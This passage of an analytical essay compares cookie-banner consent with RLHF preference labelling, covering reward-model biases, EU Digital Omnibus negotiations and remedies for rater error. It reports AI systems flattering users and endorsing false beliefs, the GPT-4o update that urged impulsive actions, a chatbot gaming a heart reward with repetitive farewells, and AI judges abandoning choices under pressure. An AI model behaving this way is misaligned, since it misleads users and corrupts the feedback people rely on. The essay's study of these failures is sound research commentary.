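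All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty. HH-RLHF's raters marked down uncertain answers too, so reward models may learn some of this penalty from the labels, though the experiment doesn't show that they do.

Reward models do not generally overcorrect yet. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on LMArena comparisons in which voters had preferred the shorter, plainer answer. On average, the models picked the voters' favourite only 32.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers selected these pairs to be difficult, so the figure is a poor guide to the models' overall accuracy.

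### Agreeing with the user

Flattery is harder to spot in a text than length because it depends on what the user believes. An answer that calls the moon landing a hoax agrees with one user and contradicts another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore define the raters' bias relative to the prompt. When a user holds a false belief, some possible answers endorse it and others correct it. They average the log-odds that raters choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one across such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the gap in reward between the two groups.

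The gap can be negative even when raters favour agreement more often than not. Suppose endorsing answers win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then −0.09, slightly in favour of correction, because the one near-unanimous loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Raters' firm rejection of the worst flattery can therefore offset their mild liking for the rest.

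For each question in which a user voiced a false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. A reward model that can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones could produce some of these results. Fein and colleagues ruled this out by using only questions a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

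### One permission or a general rule

When a visitor accepts cookies by mistake, her click gives permission to one website and covers only her own data. A single mistaken label matters even less, because a reward model combines it with thousands of others. But if many raters make the same mistake, the reward model applies it to questions that no rater has seen, and the developer then trains the chatbot to score as highly as it can with that reward model.

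That last step can turn a modest lean into a near-certainty. The training objective, average score minus a penalty for drifting, has a known solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Training multiplies the chatbot's probability of giving answer $y$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. In the length example, B scores 0.4 higher than A. Suppose the chatbot gave A and B equally often before training. With $\tau = 1$, the trained chatbot gives B 60% of the time, which is how often the raters chose it. With $\tau = 0.1$, a weaker penalty, it gives B 98% of the time.

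With the same weak penalty, the chatbot in the left-hand example gives A, the better answer, 97% of the time, compared with 98% if the labels had been perfect. A pull of 0.8 therefore lowers accuracy by one percentage point when it comes from the answer's position on the screen and the developer shuffles the answers, but it makes the chatbot wrong almost every time when it comes from length.

Real training only approximates this formula, but experiments support the direction it predicts. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N selection, more candidates increased agreement with false beliefs on questions where the rewards leaned towards endorsing them, and reduced it on the others. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small chatbots against a reward model with known biases. One chatbot's answers grew from 274 to 331 words and the other's from 301 to 318. An AI judge found both wordier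 and more flattering after training, while quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10 for one and from 3.85 to 4.02 for the other.

Penalising one learned feature can shift training towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted points for length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter but more confident, and it got more trivia questions wrong. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the change. They tested only one chatbot and one reward model, but repeated the training with four random seeds at each setting.

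### Hearts and thumbs

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows one kind of click through training at Meta. Users can put a heart on a message from the company's chatbot, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

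The researchers then trained the chatbot on this reward along with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. But people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for the reward, the chatbot began producing repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased.

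No manipulative design had distorted these clicks, and the reward model predicted them accurately. But many users probably clicked the heart to say goodbye, and training treated those clicks as requests for more responses like the ones they had just received.

OpenAI had trouble with user feedback on a much larger scale in April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

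The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so this doesn't prove that the clicks caused the flattery.

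Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may produce more flattery than training on paid raters' labels. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may favour answers that agree with a mistaken belief in the prompt partly because they hold that belief themselves. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do, because a separate rater won't always share the misconception. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

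Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in such trials, among other things. If people click thumbs up for flattery, a model trained on those clicks will also do well in a trial that counts them.

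## Ways to bring clicks and labels closer to considered judgement

OpenAI needed about a day to restore an older model, but it has no comparably quick way to stop people clicking thumbs up for flattery. Bringing clicks closer to considered judgement requires remedies that fit the cause of each problem. Shuffling two answers cancels out a habit of favouring the left-hand one, but doesn't correct for a preference for long answers. Putting "reject" beside "accept" helps visitors who wanted to refuse cookies, but does little for those who have never thought about them.

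### One click to refuse

The obvious remedy for obstruction is to require that users be able to refuse with one click. Hiding "reject" in a settings menu removed roughly 70% of rejections in the US experiment, so such a rule should bring most of them back. EU governments included one in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Under that position, a website would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose.

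Making websites wait before asking again after a refusal limits the effect of repeated requests. Suppose that a visitor who doesn't want tracking clicks "accept" by mistake 5% of the time. If a website asks her every week for four months and stops once she accepts, she has a 58% chance of ending up with tracking, compared with 5% if it asks once. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed a six-month wait, while Germany wanted three months, with exceptions that would let websites ask sooner. None of these numbers seems to be based on an experiment.

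The governments would also exempt more cookies from consent, including those a website uses to count its own visitors anonymously and those that measure ads matched only to the page. A private website with a banner like the Council's, which asks about anonymous visitor statistics, might no longer need to ask. That would save everyone a click, but visitors who would have refused could no longer do so.

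None of this changes the clicks of the 6 in 10 people who accepted on a neutral banner. If some of them accept out of habit, or because they expect the page to break if they refuse, they will still accept when "reject" is beside "accept".

### The removal of Article 88b

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a more ambitious change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. People would save their cookie preferences in central browser settings, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Under Article 88b, the browser would send those preferences to websites, which would have to obey them. News organisations and other media services would be exempt, and makers of large browsers would have four years to add the feature.

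This would address two causes, because people would no longer answer the same question repeatedly, and websites that profit from "accept" would no longer design most of the screens. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement by the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, strongly supports the aim. The Commission estimated savings of €820 million for businesses and €320 million for public bodies, plus €4.98 billion a year in productivity. Markeviciute, in *The EU's plan to tackle 'cookie fatigue'*, calls the productivity figure slightly inflated. Spread over 450 million people, it comes to about €11 each a year, much less than the US experiment's estimate of $4 a week for someone who meets a banner on every website. Both estimates assume that people would otherwise have spent the time working, which is doubtful.

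Publishers and technology firms objected. Seven media associations argued in egta's *Media concerns on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a central setting would make consent less specific than the GDPR requires and give power to browser makers. They also considered the media exemption too narrow. Alliance Digitale (2026), an industry group, warned that the change would strengthen large platforms and do little about consent fatigue. IAB Europe's *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b* said that consent would lose its context because a website could no longer explain that personalised advertising pays for free content.

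The Council's draft still contained a version of the rule on 9 June 2026, when media companies attacked it in a letter that appears in Advanced Television's *Concern expressed over EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). By 18 June, the draft no longer contained the rule. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying, and noyb says Germany, France and Poland had asked for it. The timing is consistent with lobbying, but ministers may also have found the economic arguments convincing.

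In September, a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics launched a campaign to restore Article 88b, starting with noyb's *Open Letter*. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*, reports that the coalition wants signals to bind each company separately for each purpose. The Council's ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October, then adopted a 179-page position on 21 October that still left out Article 88b (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany did not want to bring the browser signal back, and its complaints included too little protection for trade secrets and a missing impact assessment.

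Parliament could still do so, because it decides on an equal footing with the Council. It expects to adopt its position in February 2027, but its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Even after a final deal, the Council's version would give member states 24 months to write the cookie rules into national law.

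### Whether a browser setting would record a better choice

Google set out the longest case against Article 88b in a paper in the German parliament's lobby register. The paper cites a forecast that browser-level consent would cut consent rates by 60% to 65% and cost European businesses €40 billion to €50 billion a year in advertising revenue. Google gives an opt-in rate of 70% for European websites, so such a cut would leave between 25% and 28% of people consenting.

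That is close to the 2 in 10 who agreed when noyb's researchers asked an open question about data collection. Google thinks consent would fall because people would have to decide about websites they had never visited and did not know or trust. A privacy campaigner would say it would fall because websites could no longer influence what people clicked. The forecast is compatible with both explanations. In the earlier notation, Google expects a change in $j_c$, the share who would agree to the question on reflection, and the campaigner expects a smaller error, $e_c$.

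Google's main evidence is Apple's tracking prompt, which it says 78% of people refuse. Farronato's team reports much higher acceptance, about 44% in 2024. Google also finds that opt-in rises from 13% with the tracking prompt to 25% with Apple's request for its own personalised advertising, and concludes that wording matters less than centralisation. But the tracking prompt asks about one app at a time, so it can't show what happens when people make one choice for the whole web.

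Since 2020, people have been able to use Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share their data. Konrad Kollnig, a law and technology researcher, writes in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (2026) that twelve US states now require websites to honour the signal and that online advertising has not collapsed. California will require every browser to offer an opt-out signal by January 2027.

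Under the American rules, though, companies may go on sharing the data of someone who never touches the setting, whereas European law treats silence as no consent. The US evidence shows that websites can obey such a signal, but we can learn little from it about European revenue.

Google's best argument is that people's privacy choices vary between websites. It cites a survey for the French data protection authority in which 69% of users said they do not make the same choices everywhere, so a single yes or no would misrepresent them. noyb replies that the Commission's plan still allowed consent for individual websites and purposes. That meets the objection but brings back some of the work of responding to consent requests, because websites would have a strong incentive to ask for exceptions. The media exemption would also leave banners on news websites, where visitors often have to choose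 between tracking and paying.

If browsers asked for consent, Google would design Chrome's consent screen while having a stake in the choice, because it also sells advertising. Google itself worries that publishers would depend on the "choice architecture of a third party". A browser rule would need to require equal buttons and a sensible default, or the browser's screen would have the same problem as cookie banners.

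With those requirements, a browser setting would probably save users more time than any improvement to banners and would make manipulation easier to police. But users' choices might not be any more considered, because choosing once for the whole web is closer to answering a survey about privacy in general than to deciding what to share with a particular shop.

### Remedies for labels, and what they cost

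Developers can change a rating screen without waiting for legislation. The experiments described earlier provide at least indirect evidence for most of the remedies below.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Cost or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the answers | A lean to one side of the screen | The lean cancels over many labels | Biases towards length or tone remain |
| Offer "no preference" | Having to choose without an opinion | Workers used it in 39% of web page comparisons | It hides small but real preferences |
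| Train raters | Misunderstanding the task | Training moved choices towards a rule by up to 22 points in the driving game | One of the two rules did not carry over to a new game |
| Hire experts | Missing knowledge | Experts caught errors that Chatbot Arena's visitors missed | Lawyers can cost $400 an hour, and experts still disagree |
| Ask after the outcome | Mistaken beliefs | A chatbot trained this way left 23% of shoppers with regrets, compared with 64% | Someone has to observe or simulate an outcome |
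| Pay a bonus for accuracy | Too little effort | Beck's team found no effect from a small bonus | It can reward a consistent bias |
| Pay by the hour, without a tight timer | Skimming | No direct test on preference labels | The developer gets fewer labels for the money |

The evidence is most persuasive for asking people after they know the outcome, because they changed their verdicts when they learned the facts. This method suits purchases and computer code better than consolation or political argument, where no later event proves an answer right.

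An expert at $400 an hour costs about as much as twenty of Google's contract raters. A lawyer is still the better choice for judging a legal clause that sounds right but is wrong, because twenty raters who all miss the error will only reinforce it in the reward model. But there is little reason to assume that a lawyer is better than the raters at judging whether a condolence message sounds sincere.

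### Asking the same thing twice

Repetition can reveal problems that a single label conceals. Ghafouri and colleagues match each kind of check to an error:

- Repeating an item in a later session detects non-attitudes.
- Rewording an item while keeping its meaning detects constructed preferences.
- Randomising the order detects raters who settle for the first acceptable answer.
- Asking several questions about one quality detects raters who understand its name differently.

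They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and redesigning the question when people seem to construct their preferences. This sounds sensible, but a simple version of the filter does something odd. Suppose raters have a real but weak preference and choose A over B 75% of the time. The developer asks everyone twice and discards anyone who gives two different answers. Of those who remain, the share who chose A is

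$$\frac{0.75^2}{0.75^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.9.$$

Keeping only the labels that match when an item is repeated turns a 75–25 split into 90–10 and doubles the gap between the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, from 1.10 to 2.20. The gap doubles exactly for any starting split, because the filter squares the odds and so doubles their logarithm. The filter also keeps half of the people who choose at random both times, because their answers match by chance. Repeated items are therefore safer for measuring a dataset's reliability than for cleaning it label by label. Repeating one pair in ten raises the labelling bill by about a tenth.

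Repeating a question won't reveal that a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". To detect this, the developer has to ask raters what they meant or compare how different groups answer related questions.

### Narrower questions, reasons and discussion

Splitting "which is better?" into questions about accuracy, tone and usefulness removes some of that ambiguity, but the developer must then combine the ratings. If response A is more accurate and response B is kinder, the developer has to decide how much kindness counts, which each rater used to decide for herself. The questions may also omit something, since Nvidia's raters often preferred one of two responses they had scored as equally helpful.

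Wu suggests making raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. The order matters because people who explain a choice afterwards may give reasons for an answer they never chose. A rater who names accuracy first at least knows what to check. But she may instead name whatever is easiest to defend, such as the number of facts, and then overlook a patronising tone that would have put her off. The developer should ask for reasons whichever answer she picks, so that neither choice takes more typing.

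Discussion could help when one rater has spotted something the others missed. It could equally let a confident rater talk the others out of a correct answer, and the agreement score would rise in both cases. There is no direct evidence that either reasons or discussion brings preference labels closer to considered judgement. Discussion is also expensive. Having five raters, each paid $20 an hour, discuss one pair for 20 minutes costs about $33, on top of paying for their reading time.

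### AI judges under pressure

An AI judge doesn't get tired or need a bonus, so a developer might prefer to have a language model do the comparing. Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers on 200 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model first picked an answer and explained why. The experimenter then replied in one of three ways:

1. In the control condition, the reply correctly named the model's choice and asked it to elaborate.
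2. In the misattribution condition, the reply was equally calm but named the other answer as the model's choice.
3. In the pressure condition, the reply named the choice correctly but pushed the model to change it.

Nine models accepted a false account of their choice in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%. In a separate pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false accounts. In the one it accepted, it praised the focus and clarity of an answer it had just called unhelpful and repetitive.

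Pressure made models abandon their choices far more often, even models that could correct a false statement about what they had chosen. Wu excluded two models because of a flaw in the procedure, and the median model among the other thirteen gave up its choice 91.4% of the time.

Wu also asked the models to choose without giving reasons, to see whether they relied on their own written explanations. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false account rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This is the surge reported in Wu's abstract, but it was unusual. Only four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept the false account, and six resisted it almost perfectly whether or not they gave reasons.

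These results are a weaker objection to AI labelling than they first appear. A developer can start a fresh conversation for every pair, record the first choice and never argue with the judge. Wu didn't put human raters under similar pressure, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have kept to their choices. The models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were well behind the best available by December 2026. The danger is greater when a judge takes part in a longer exchange, or perhaps when the answer it is judging contains a plea for a good score, though Wu didn't test such pleas.

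Shared errors are a more ordinary problem. A thousand labels from one model can all share the same bias, whereas some of the differences among a thousand human raters cancel out. If the model learned from human labels, it may also have learned the raters' preference for lists. Software bugs can also affect a whole dataset. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from an AI model. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

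### Written principles and the remaining human labels

Developers can also give an AI judge written principles to apply. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares answers against such principles and its judgements replace human labels. Anthropic originally used it for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Outsiders can examine and criticise written principles much more easily than the habits of several hundred raters. But "most helpful" is as ambiguous in a principle as it is on a rating screen, and the model now has to interpret it instead of the raters.

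It is hard to establish how much human preference data developers still used in 2026. Ghafouri's team and Wu both describe RLHF as the dominant way to align language models, but neither measures how many of the labels come from people. Thousands of pay rates advertised for AI trainers in December show that companies still pay for human judgement. Those jobs include writing examples and marking work against a rubric, so they can't be converted into a number of pairwise labels. D'Alonzo's team complains that developers disclose too little about their labelling. Without that disclosure, any percentage would be a guess.

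People still matter even where they supply few labels, because they have to write the principles and check the AI judge. Ghafouri and colleagues apply their argument to any setting where developers treat human judgements as the correct answer, including constitutional AI and model evaluation.

### When help becomes steering

Most of these remedies involve telling people something before they choose, so somebody has to decide what to tell them. The parties to the cookie dispute disagree about this. Publishers want to explain that advertising pays for the article, while noyb wants visitors to know that a banner often covers data sharing with many other companies. Both facts are relevant, and a visitor who hears only one may decide differently from a visitor who hears only the other.

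A developer also influences labels by withholding information from raters. For example, a rater who doesn't know that a drug dose is dangerous can't give a considered judgement on an answer that recommends it. This is the best argument for guidance, and it is hard to reject for factual questions.

Dandekar's team uses accuracy to distinguish informing raters, such as by showing them representative footage of a car, from manipulating them, such as by hiding its crashes. This test rules out lies and obvious concealment. It is harder to apply to a selection of true statements, because "representative" is easy to define for a car's driving record and much harder to define for the arguments about abortion or free speech.

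Another test could be whether people endorse their choice after learning how someone influenced it. A banner would fail this test with the students who regretted their cookie choices in Machuletz and Böhme's experiment. But the influence can also produce the endorsement. Wu cites studies in which people were unknowingly given a face they had not chosen, or a reversed version of their political answers, and later shifted their preferences or voting intentions to match. They could then sincerely endorse a view that an experimenter had given them.

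Having opposing parties write the guidance together would help. Publishers and privacy groups could each supply two sentences for a browser's consent screen, and regulators could test whether visitors understood them. Raters don't get guidance from opposing parties, because the developer writes the guidelines, trains the raters and decides who passes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people an AI system affects should negotiate the standards for its role. Negotiated standards would have a better claim to legitimacy, although they could still be wrong about medicine.

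A developer could collect a sample of labels from raters who have not seen the guidance and publish how those labels differ from the guided ones. Few people would defend the unguided labels on questions about drug doses. But on questions about abortion, outsiders could see how far the company's guidelines had moved the raters and argue about whether the guidelines should have done so.
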